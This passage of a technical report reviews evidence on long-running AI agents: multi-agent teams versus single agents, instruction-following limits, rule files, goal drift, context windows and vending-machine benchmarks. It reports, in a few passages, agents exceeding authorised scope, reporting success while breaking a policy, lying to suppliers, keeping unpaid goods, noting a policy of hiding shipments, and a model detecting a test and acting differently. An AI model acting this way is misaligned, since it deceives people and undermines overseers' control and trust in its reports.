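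The factor of 17.2 for independent agents is an estimate, from the tokens in the records, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, which is an odd thing to measure in agents that don't communicate. It doesn't mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Their failure rate was 63%, about 1.2 times the 53% rate for one agent. In the researchers' statistical analysis, the factor did not have a significant effect of its own on success.

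Independent agents did badly partly because the study joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so any agent's mistake could pass into the final answer. A majority vote or a test could have removed some of these mistakes.

The orchestrator acted as a checkpoint, and its teams left out necessary context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. They also contradicted themselves less often. This is some evidence that summaries don't always lose what matters, at least in short tasks. The three arrangements in which agents communicated made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, but none solved many more tasks, and the hybrid solved slightly fewer. The hybrid's agents exchanged messages through the orchestrator and with each other, and 12.4% of cases involved a misread message, a conflict over who should do what, or agents with different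 versions of the facts.

More agents also meant disproportionately more turns. The researchers fitted the total for *n* agents with the formula

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)¹·⁷²⁴

which predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They concluded that, with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. But when they varied the size of the team, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, so the limit seems to depend on the model and the arrangement.

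*The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book by the software engineer Fred Brooks, made a similar point about people. Adding programmers to a late project makes it later, because newcomers need training and everyone has more colleagues to talk to. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looks for the same effect in agents that build web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams, while total use kept rising as the team grew. Neither figure measures whether the applications worked better.

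### One agent against several at equal cost

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single agents with teams given the same budget of reasoning tokens, on questions that require connecting several facts in a chain. Across three families of models, a single agent did at least as well as the teams. The paper also finds that faulty control of token budgets, particularly with Gemini 2.5, and flaws in standard benchmarks can make teams look better than they are.

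The paper explains the result with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let *X* be everything the first agent has read, *M* the message it writes and *Y* the right answer. If the agent writes *M* using only *X*, then

*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A second agent that reads only the message can't know more about the answer than the original text contained. If a brief for the discount module leaves out the late rounding, no amount of thought about the brief will recover it.

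The theorem concerns the information available to a model, which may fail to use it. A model might overlook a line of code among 800,000 tokens but notice it in a brief of 30,000. The paper's argument therefore assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly. The paper predicts that teams become competitive when a single agent uses its context badly, or when the team can spend more. A subagent that can open the old code itself also isn't limited to the message.

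*PACE* (2026) lists further comparisons, most of them about debate, in which several agents answer the same question and then discuss it. Ferreira and colleagues ran 23 models 5,500 times and found that debate often did no better than a majority vote with the same budget. Nguyen and colleagues found that a vote among one model's answers matched or beat debate in 93% of settings. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that reaching consensus took 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction and was no more accurate.

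These results are a good reason not to use discussion among copies of a model. They are less informative about the port, where the agents would work on different modules, because debate repeats work instead of dividing it and short reasoning questions take up little of a context window.

### Do stronger models make division unnecessary?

In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) summarised the first 180 combinations from the large comparison and concluded that smarter models increase the need for multi-agent systems, provided that the arrangement suits the task. In the journal version with all 260 combinations, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) instead emphasised their finding that adding agents is unlikely to help once a single agent's success rate on a task reaches about 45%.

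The threshold comes from a formula that the researchers fitted to the results. In its main terms, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*b*

where *b* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect becomes negative when *b* exceeds 0.17, which corresponds to about 45%. On software repair and command-line tasks, this rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases.

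The evidence for the exact threshold is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the first number, 0.040, runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be considerably lower or higher. The second number is no longer statistically significant once the analysis corrects for having only six benchmarks. The tendency of teams to do well on the tasks that a single agent does well remains significant, but it does not show that teams stop helping. The averages also include exceptions. Peers improved on a single agent that already completed 63% of office tasks, and an orchestrator lowered a 34% success rate on command-line tasks. The journal version calls the threshold a practical rule for choosing an arrangement rather than a universal principle.

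The researchers also tried three newer models on web research:

| Model | One agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% |

All three models had the same score on a general index of ability, but the two Gemini models gained much more from dividing the work. A stronger model therefore doesn't make teams useless on every task. How well the model does the particular job alone matters more than its general ability. A single agent may rarely finish a three-day job, which would put the job below the threshold. But the threshold comes from runs of a few turns and may not apply to a job that long.

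A company could also save money by using a weaker model for some roles. On 100 web research tasks, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong subagents did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak subagents in all three model families. The success rates were 21% against 19% for OpenAI's models, 42% against 37% for Anthropic's and 23% against 18% for Google's. Differences this small could be chance with so few tasks, but they don't support the idea that only the orchestrator needs a strong model.

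Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, describes moving from a team of agents back to a single agent. Its assistant, Rovo, used to have an orchestrator and a specialist subagent for each product, such as Jira or the chat program Slack. The orchestrator received only the specialists' summaries, without the raw results or error details. It repeated searches, missed connections between products and had trouble recovering from failures. Atlassian calls the old design a workaround for earlier models, which couldn't handle long contexts and long lists of tools.

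In the new design, one model uses all the tools in one context for up to 150 rounds. If a search fails, the model that chose it also reads the error message and decides what to do next. The scaffold keeps the list of tools short by showing a one-line summary of each, and the model asks for the full description when it needs one.

When Atlassian removed the specialists, accuracy on its own set of difficult questions rose from 71% to 77%, as judged by a language model. A measure of satisfaction among real users rose by only 0.83%. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from removing the specialists, because Atlassian changed several other things at the same time. The old system stopped after a few rounds, while the new one can run for more than a hundred. The time limit also doubled from 10 to 20 minutes, and the scaffold now manages the context window.

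Atlassian also kept some division of work. If a question has several separate parts, such as incident reports, software bugs and customer feedback about the same fault, the agent starts a copy of itself for each part. Every copy has the full set of tools and a clean context, and it returns a finished result. The old subagents divided the work by product, so a single line of reasoning often had to pass between several of them. Now each copy can follow its own part of the question through every product.

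The specialists' product knowledge is now in written guides. Each guide explains when to use each tool, the usual sequences of steps and the common mistakes. The agent reads a product's guide when a task involves that product.

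## Do more written rules make agents more reliable?

Atlassian's product guides are one kind of written rule. The port's rule file requires every agent to keep the database format, and the company could add a hundred more instructions about naming, testing and style. Each might prevent a mistake, but the model would have to recall and apply them all while doing the work.

### How a rule reaches the model

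A standing instruction can enter the context window in several ways. The developer can put it in the system prompt, a block of text at the start of the input that most models are trained to prioritise. It can also go in a project rule file, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which is stored with the code and which the scaffold copies into the window when a session begins. It can be part of a written procedure for one job, such as releasing a new version, which the agent opens when needed. The scaffold can also insert a reminder during the run, for example before every edit.

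The model receives all of these only as text. Training makes it likely to follow an instruction, but everything else in the window also influences what it writes. When the worker on module 87 names a function, the rule file may specify one style while the 30 files it has just read use another.

Whether rules are placed in the system prompt or the user's message can make a difference, but not a predictable one. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, tested five models with up to 160 rules at a time. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 5.

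### How many rules can a model keep at once?

Suppose a model keeps each of 100 rules 99% of the time, independently of the others. As with steps, the chances multiply, so the chance that it keeps all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. To keep all 100 rules 90% of the time, it would have to keep each one 99.9% of the time. Long jobs make this harder because the same rules apply repeatedly. If ten rules apply to each of the port's 120 modules, the agents have 1,200 opportunities to break one. Even if they kept the rule on 99.99% of those occasions, they would finish the port without a violation only 89% of the time.

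*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a test called IFScale. The researchers asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 particular words, such as "accountability", and a program counted how many appeared. When given 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, both reasoning models, were almost perfect up to about 150 words and then declined. GPT-4.1 declined steadily from the start, while the weakest models soon fell to between 7% and 15%. With 150 to 200 words, models were generally more likely to include those near the top of the list. With more than 300, they missed words throughout the list, so putting the important rules first helped less.

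Those results are out of date. Arize, which sells software for monitoring agents, repeated the test in 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750, while GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words on a list of 5,000.

However, a model that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still omits 50, and including a word is an easy rule to follow. Arize itself describes the result as evidence that long lists of instructions can work, but says it doesn't prove that models follow every kind of instruction.

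Eliav's test was stricter. The models wrote a short essay, which passed only if it followed every rule. Five rules set the length, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. The last column below shows how often a model would have to follow each rule to produce each result, if all the rules were equally difficult and independent.

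| Number of rules | Claude Sonnet 5 essays that kept every rule | Implied rate per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 75% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 24% | 96.5% |
| 80 | 0% | Not defined |

If the model had still kept each rule 99.4% of the time with 40 rules, 77% of its essays would have passed. Adding rules therefore seems to have made each one harder to keep. Part of the reason may be that it is hard to fit dozens of required words into a short essay of a set length. None of the other four models passed more than 2% of the time with 80 rules.

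Some kinds of rule cause problems in much smaller numbers. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or avoiding a certain letter. GPT-5.5 did best, but it followed every rule in fewer than half of its answers once there were seven. Twelve of the models fell below half with three rules or fewer. Each added rule reduced compliance with requirements for the structure of the whole text about twice as much as compliance with requirements for particular words.

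On average, models given *k* rules followed about 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹ of them, or about 41% for eight rules. They followed all eight in 5.7% of answers. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, which would put that figure close to 0.41⁸, or less than 0.1%. The gap is probably due to large differences between models, since a few strong ones can account for most of the complete successes. Planning the answer first did not help. Self-correction or taking the best of five attempts let models handle only one or two more rules.

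The number of rules is therefore a poor guide to how hard a rule file is to follow. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given one rule at a time, always obeyed a ban on commas but produced an exact number of characters only 62% of the time. When it wrote code, it always got the indentation right but followed a rule on the length of variable names only 79% of the time. An ordinary program could check all four rules without error.

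### Do rule files help coding agents?

A model may follow a rule without doing better work. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether project rule files help coding agents solve real programming tasks. They used 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from less-known projects whose developers had written such a file. Four agents, running models from 2025, attempted each task without a file and with a model-generated one. On the 138 tasks, the agents were also tested with the developers' own file.

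| Type of file and project | Change in success | Extra steps | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, popular projects | −0.5% | 2.5 | 20% |
| Generated, less-known projects | −2% | 3.9 | 23% |
| Developer-written, less-known projects | +2.4% | 3.3 | Up to 19% |

None of these changes in success was statistically significant. Developer-written files did significantly better than generated ones, but the size of the advantage is unclear. The paper's introduction gives it as 7%, while the averages in the table suggest about 4.4%.

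The files affected what the agents did. Agents used uv, a program that installs Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. Most generated files contained an overview of the project, but the overviews did not help agents find the relevant code sooner. GPT-5.1 mini searched for the rule file and reread it, although its contents were already in the context window. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that an agent can't find elsewhere in the project.

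*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no clear effect on success. Claude Code solved 53% of the tasks without a rule file and 56% with one, while OpenAI's Codex solved 59% without and 57% with. In runs that almost succeeded, Khatri found bugs and poor design choices that the information in the file would not have prevented. But the study had only 17 tasks, and Khatri calculated that an experiment of that size would detect a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time.

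Rule files can also save effort. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that they cut the average run from 163 seconds to 130 and that agents wrote 20% less text. One of Khatri's projects suggests how this can happen. Its file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the warning in every prompt, Claude Code ran the suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished in about a quarter less time. The comparison covered only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the experiment. Still, it makes sense that a file would save money if it prevents wasted work and cost more if it requires more testing.

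Written rules showed their clearest benefit in an experiment in *Precedent or Intent?* (2026). A program already contained six functions that did something one way, and the researchers wanted the next function to do it differently. Without guidance, none of 60 attempts produced working code in the new style. With a written rule that named the new style and gave it priority over the existing code, 59 of 60 attempts succeeded. With an example but no rule, 38 did.

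Almost all the attempts passed the tests, whichever style they used, so counting only passed tests, as Khatri and Gloaguen and colleagues did, would have shown no benefit from the rule. This probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies. A rule helps most when it settles a choice that the agent can't infer from the code, and the usual tests may not check that choice.

In the port, the rule about the database format settles such a choice, because the agents can't see the other programs that use the database. A rule to "write clean Go" adds little. A mistaken rule, such as the note about whole cents, can do more harm if the agents follow it reliably.

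### Conflicting and unnecessary rules

A hundred rules form 4,950 pairs, and nobody is likely to check every pair for conflicts. In the port, the instruction to produce the same invoices and the note about whole cents each look sensible, and they conflict only when the old program carries a fraction of a cent from one module to another. The rule in *Precedent or Intent?* worked well partly because it made clear what took priority.

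Models differ in how they handle contradictory instructions. Deccan AI, a company that tests models, reports that GPT-5.2 scored about 70% whether its instructions were consistent or contradictory, and often pointed out the conflict. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 78.6% when instructions were in tension but only 44.8% when they contradicted each other. It often tried to follow both without mentioning the conflict, and fully met neither. This is the company's own test, and the scores depend on what it counts as a good response to an impossible request. Pointing out a conflict is useful if somebody can resolve it, but nobody may be available overnight during the port, so the rule file needs to specify which rule takes precedence.

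Other rules concern situations that never arise. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of rule-following in coding agents, marks such rules as "not applicable" rather than as kept. Suppose 80 of 100 rules don't apply to a module and the agent breaks 4 of the other 20. It would score 80% on the rules that applied, but 96% if the unused rules counted as kept.

An unused rule still takes up space in the window and may distract the model. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 16-section rule file that cut the average length of a small model's code from 1,041 characters to 454. The code was slightly shorter without four of the sections, which covered process and budgets. But the test used 40 tasks and measured only length, and a rule for a rare case can be valuable when that case occurs. The scaffold could show the tax rules only to the workers on tax modules, if it can recognise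 which modules those are.

### Rules and goals during a long run

An agent that follows a rule at first may not keep following it. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports that the odds of a coding agent following a rule fell by about 5.6% with each additional function it wrote. If that decline were constant, an agent that followed a rule 95% of the time at first would follow it about 86% of the time after 20 more functions. The decline was uneven, however, and appeared in only two of the three tasks where the researchers could look for it. They found it after seeing the data, so another experiment needs to confirm it.

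Longer inputs may be one cause. *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) also reports that long contexts make it harder for models to follow their system instructions. A scaffold can repeat important rules during the run, and it may have to if compaction drops them from the history.

An agent can also gradually stop pursuing its overall goal, a problem called goal drift. For example, an agent in the port that spends hours trying to make invoices match may begin to treat this as its whole job and stop taking into account that other programs need the database.

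*Technical Report* (2025) tested whether agents drift from their goals over more than 100,000 tokens of context. Agents received a goal, then either faced competing goals or had to pursue a different goal first as a means to the assigned one. Every agent drifted more when long runs were combined with pressure to change course, though some resisted much better than others. The paper found evidence that agents became more likely to continue earlier behaviour patterns as their context grew.

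Newer agents resist direct pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents traded stocks for an imaginary hedge fund, with instructions to maximise its profits. Recent models mostly kept to this goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when they were given the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, many did not return to the original goal. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the mistakes came from another model.

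Agents organised by roles routinely hand work over to one another, and some roles may use cheaper models. If an orchestrator has drifted from its goal, a stronger model that takes over using its notes may also adopt its priorities. Restating the original goal at each handover might help, but a rule about which instructions have priority may not be enough. In the trading experiment, how well a model followed such rules was a poor predictor of whether it would resist drift.

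### Rules that a program enforces

A written rule against changing the database format makes a violation less likely, while withholding the permission blocks it whatever the model writes, unless the agent finds another way in. Programs can enforce several other kinds of rule:

| Written rule | Enforcement by a program | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Do not add columns to the database | The agent's account can't change the tables | The agent puts the new data in an unused text field |
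| Test the module before finishing | The scaffold runs the tests and rejects a module that fails | The tests miss the mistake |
| Report the results in a fixed format | The scaffold rejects any other format | The report has the right format but false contents |
| Get a review before adding code | The workflow does not continue without an approval | The reviewer approves faulty code |

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an evaluation of ContextCov, a program that turns the rules in AGENTS.md files into checks outside the model. Compliance was 67.0% with the rules only in the prompt and 88.3% when the same rules were turned into checks, which still left many violations. If each figure were the chance of following a single rule, independently of the others, an agent given ten rules would follow all of them 2% of the time without the checks and 29% with them.

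Enforcement also leaves the model with fewer rules to follow. Suppose formatting programs and permissions enforce 60 of the 100 rules in the first example. The chance that the model follows all of the other 40 is 67%, compared with 37% for all 100.

Turning a rule into a check can also reveal that its wording is vague. In a small trial of *ZORO* (2026), a tool that makes coding agents show evidence that they followed the rules, 12 programmers each did two tasks. The agents followed 78% of the enforced rules in the first task and 94% in the second. Between the tasks, the programmers reworded 13 rules that the agents had applied incorrectly, and the agents then applied 12 of them correctly. The two tasks may have differed in difficulty, so better wording may not explain the whole improvement.

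A check works only if somebody has thought of it beforehand. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that planned staff leave, ignored a policy that days off must be consecutive, and reported success. A few lines of code could have rejected the plan, but the person who set up the task would have had to write them. The agent's own tests are no substitute for such checks. In an experiment for *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Codex wrote code that passed the tests it ran but failed the author's hidden tests.

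Many useful instructions can't be turned into exact checks. No program can fully decide whether code is easy to understand, whether a request is unclear enough to need a clarifying question, or whether a change goes beyond what the task requires. Spotify uses a language model to judge whether changes go beyond the task. The judge also works from written instructions, but it has only one question to answer and doesn't have to write the code.

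Rules against exceeding one's authority are especially hard to make complete, because an agent can do so in ways that nobody listed. More capable models have not solved this problem. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model for long-running tasks had taken unwanted actions during internal use. In response, the company paused access and added monitoring before restoring it. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026), the model tended in those tests to act beyond its authorised scope without checking back.

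Making agents more cautious can also make them less persistent. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems said it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Agents that work for three days without help need this persistence. If the database refuses a change, the company wants the agent to look for another solution in the code, but not for an account with more permissions.

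## How much does a longer context window help?

Several of the failures so far began because an agent lacked text it needed. The worker on the discount module never saw the invoice module, and compaction can drop a rule that the orchestrator read on Monday. A window large enough for the whole port would remove the need to choose what each agent reads. Whether that would make the agents reliable depends on how much such a window costs and how well a model uses a very long input.

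### Why the window is finite

Nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, known as a query, a key and a value. To process token *i*, it compares that token's query *qᵢ* with the key of every token so far and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

weight of token *j* = exp(*qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d*) / Σ exp(*qᵢ* · *kₗ* / √*d*)

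Here *d* is the length of the lists, and the sum runs over all tokens *l* up to *i*. The model then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. This operation, called attention, lets a new line of Go code depend on a rounding rule 700,000 tokens earlier.

An input of *n* tokens requires *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons, which is about 500,000 for a thousand tokens and 500 billion for a million. An input ten times as long therefore requires about a hundred times as many comparisons, and the model repeats them many times across its layers. The rest of the model's work grows only in proportion to length, so attention accounts for most of the computation only when the input is long. Some newer designs compare each token with only part of the earlier text, which takes less computation but may skip the part that matters.

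Memory is the second limit. The computer stores the keys and values of each token to avoid recomputing them for every new one, and this store grows in proportion to the input. Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers, each of which stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token. A million tokens for a single user would take up 328 gigabytes, more than four graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each can hold. Developers have found ways to compress the store, but it still grows with the input.

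A model also has to learn to use distant text, and ordinary training gives it little practice. Few documents run to a million tokens, and training on them takes a lot of compute. Even in a long document, nearby text is usually enough to predict the next token. *Lost in the Middle* (2023), a study of how models use long inputs, cites earlier research in which longer contexts improved the prediction of only a few tokens.

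Developers have nevertheless enlarged the window. The standard version of GPT-4 had a window of about 8,000 tokens in March 2023. Two years later, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested models with windows of 100,000 to 2 million tokens. By the end of 2025, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all offered models with windows of about a million tokens.

### How long does a million tokens last?

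If each turn of an agent's loop adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning, code and tool output, a million-token window holds 500 turns. The port takes 3,000 turns between Monday morning and Wednesday evening, or about 58 hours, so the window would fill in less than ten hours. Working for 24 hours would add about 2.5 million tokens. If the agent began by reading the whole old program, the remaining 200,000 tokens would last for 100 turns, or less than two hours.

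An agent processes far more tokens in total than its window holds at one time, because it rereads its whole history on every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, by turn 500 the agent has processed 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 1,000,000 tokens, or about 250 million. Storing the keys and values reduces the computation needed for this rereading, but each new token still has to be compared with everything before it. An agent reported to have processed 250 million tokens may therefore have a history that fits into one window.

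### Advertised length and useful length

A model that accepts a million tokens may still use them badly. *Lost in the Middle* tested how well models use information at different positions in the context. In one task, the model had to answer a question from a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. In another, it had to find the value for a given key in a long list of pairs. According to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), which extends the work to questions that need several facts, accuracy was highest when the information was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. No model in the study used all positions equally well.

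The pattern changed with longer inputs. *HELMET* (2024) placed a fact at six evenly spaced depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with facts near the end of the input and had trouble with those in the middle and earlier. On long inputs, they often did better with facts in the middle than at the start. The top of the prompt may therefore not be the best place for the most important rule.

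Some of this weakness comes from training. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) proposed that models had not learned that any position in a long input can matter. The researchers built artificial questions whose answers depended on one or more passages of about 128 tokens within inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Training a small model, Mistral-7B, on these questions greatly reduced its loss of information from the middle of long inputs.

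Input length matters as well as position. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) evaluated 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. "Context rot" has since become a common name for what this report calls context degradation.

A longer input can reduce a model's performance even when the model can retrieve all the relevant information. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and programming. Even with perfect retrieval, their performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, at lengths well within the advertised limit. The fall was similar when the researchers put all the evidence immediately before the question, so it did not depend on where the evidence was. It also occurred when the extra text contained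 nothing distracting.

The attention formula suggests one possible cause. The weights add up to one, so every extra token reduces the weight left for the others. Suppose one relevant token scores 10 points higher than all the others, which score the same. Its share of the weight is *e*¹⁰ / (*e*¹⁰ + *n* − 1), or 96% among a thousand tokens but only 2% among a million. Real models combine many attention calculations and can learn to make sharper distinctions, so this is only an illustration of how length alone could do harm.

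The same study found a simple remedy, which is to have the model recite the evidence it has retrieved before it solves the problem. This turns a long-context task into a short-context one. In the port, a worker could copy out the tax rules before translating them. The remedy works only when the agent knows which lines it needs, so it would not help the worker on the discount module, which doesn't know.

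All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so their percentages do not describe the best current systems. The newer evidence is mixed. In Arize's test, GPT-5.5 handled far longer lists of required words than earlier models. But the large models that Rahman and colleagues tested in 2026 became less accurate at finding an agent's first mistake as the runs got longer. A longer run also has more steps where that mistake could be, so the amount of text may not have been the only reason.

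### Finding one fact or using every line

A test that hides one fact in a long text measures a task that agents can often do without a long window. If a worker needs the sales tax rate for Ohio, an ordinary search program can return just the relevant line out of 80,000. A good score on such a test is a minimum requirement for project work.

Other questions require nearly all the text. To find out whether any module relies on fractions of a cent, an agent has to check every line that handles money. The chances of assessing each line correctly multiply, as they do for steps and rules. If there are 1,000 such lines and the model has an independent 99.9% chance of assessing each one correctly, it has only a 37% chance of assessing them all correctly.

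The lines also affect one another. A thousand lines form almost half a million pairs, and the rounding mistake involves only one of them. Arize's result doesn't cover these interactions, because a model can include each required word without considering the others. A program can help by listing every line that calls a rounding function or by running test orders. But the old program also passes on fractions in places where no rounding function appears, and somebody has to think to look there.

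Longer windows help most with this second kind of question, because both modules fit in the window at once. Small losses of accuracy also add up fastest on these questions.

### A business over millions of tokens

Backlund and Petersson tested whether agents can stay on course in a long job made of easy steps. The agent ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It searched for wholesalers, ordered by email, set prices and collected the takings, while a subagent filled the machine. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row.

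At each step, the scaffold gave the model only the most recent 30,000 tokens of history, but the agent could keep notes in three kinds of database. Most runs used about 25 million tokens in total, roughly what a model would process by reading a nearly full 30,000-token history a thousand times.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218 over five runs. A person who had never seen the task reached $844 in one attempt. In its best run, Sonnet tracked its stock and detected that sales rose at weekends. In its worst run, it made no sales and ended with a net worth of $476.

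Runs usually went wrong in the same way. A supplier confirmed an order and gave a delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told the subagent to fill the machine, although the delivery might come later in the day. When the subagent reported an error, the agent treated it as a crisis, even though waiting a few hours would have solved the problem.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent announced that the business had closed, then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and sent the supplier legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. For about 1,300 messages, an agent running on o3-mini described its tool calls in words instead of making them. Few agents recovered, but one running on Gemini 2.0 Flash eventually compared the date of the delivery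 email with the date of its failed attempt and started selling again. The alarmed messages that filled the agents' histories may have made further ones more likely, as in self-conditioning, but the experiment did not test this.

### Did the runs fail when the memory filled up?

Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which each model stopped selling with the day on which its 30,000 tokens filled up:

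| Model | Sales stopped (day) | Memory full (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.167. Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input alone could not explain the failures. The best models kept selling for weeks after the history stopped growing, and 30,000 tokens was far below what any of the models could accept.

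The correlation rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose average and worst results are identical and so may come from a single run. Even a correlation that high is limited evidence that full memory caused the failures, because an agent that does little each day fills its memory later and may also take more days to reach its first crisis.

The table also doesn't show whether forgetting caused some of the harm, because seven of the nine models stopped selling after their memory had filled and the oldest text had begun to drop out. The individual runs are more informative. An agent doesn't need a message from two months ago to realise that a delivery due today may not have arrived yet.

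In another experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents with 60,000 tokens of history did worse than agents with 10,000. Each setting had only five runs and the results varied widely, so the experiment does not show that a shorter history is better in general. It does suggest that doubling the history would not have fixed that model's failures.

### What current models earn

*Vending-Bench 2* is a newer version of the test, also by Andon Labs. Agents run the machine for a simulated year and are scored on the money in the bank at the end. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agents have better tools for notes and reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs puts the output at 60 to 100 million tokens per run, which would be at least 10,000 per message. The total probably includes text that the model reread.

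According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a third-party summary, the benchmark's scaffold limits the agent's history to 69,000 tokens and trims it automatically. If so, even the best-scoring agents work with a context window that is small by current standards.

Agents now do far better on Vending-Bench than in 2025. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported average balances of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The best models find good prices and use their tools at a steady rate all year, without the decline seen in earlier agents. A year with GPT-6 Sol cost $104 in model fees, compared with $810 for Astra.

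Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, four times Astra's result. General ability is an imperfect guide to performance on this benchmark. In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led a widely used index of model intelligence. In the same month, it came only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item. The model had detected that it was being tested and inferred that suppliers' failures and customers' complaints might be part of the test. It ordered too little to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly, and more memory would not have corrected this caution.

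The bank balance also does not show whether an agent broke its constraints. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods that it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote a standing policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. Such a note would keep the misconduct going no matter how often the scaffold trimmed the history.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a harder version, with 20 machines in different kinds of places, one shared warehouse and a catalogue of 1,372 products. Customer demand is based on real sales records. Orders take about three days to arrive, and each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. Agents started with 40,000 yuan and ran the network for 180 simulated days, with a notebook that compaction did not erase. For comparison, the researchers wrote an ordinary program that estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales and restocks the machines weekly.

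| Manager | Average final assets (yuan) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 |
| Rule-based program | 210,970 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 |

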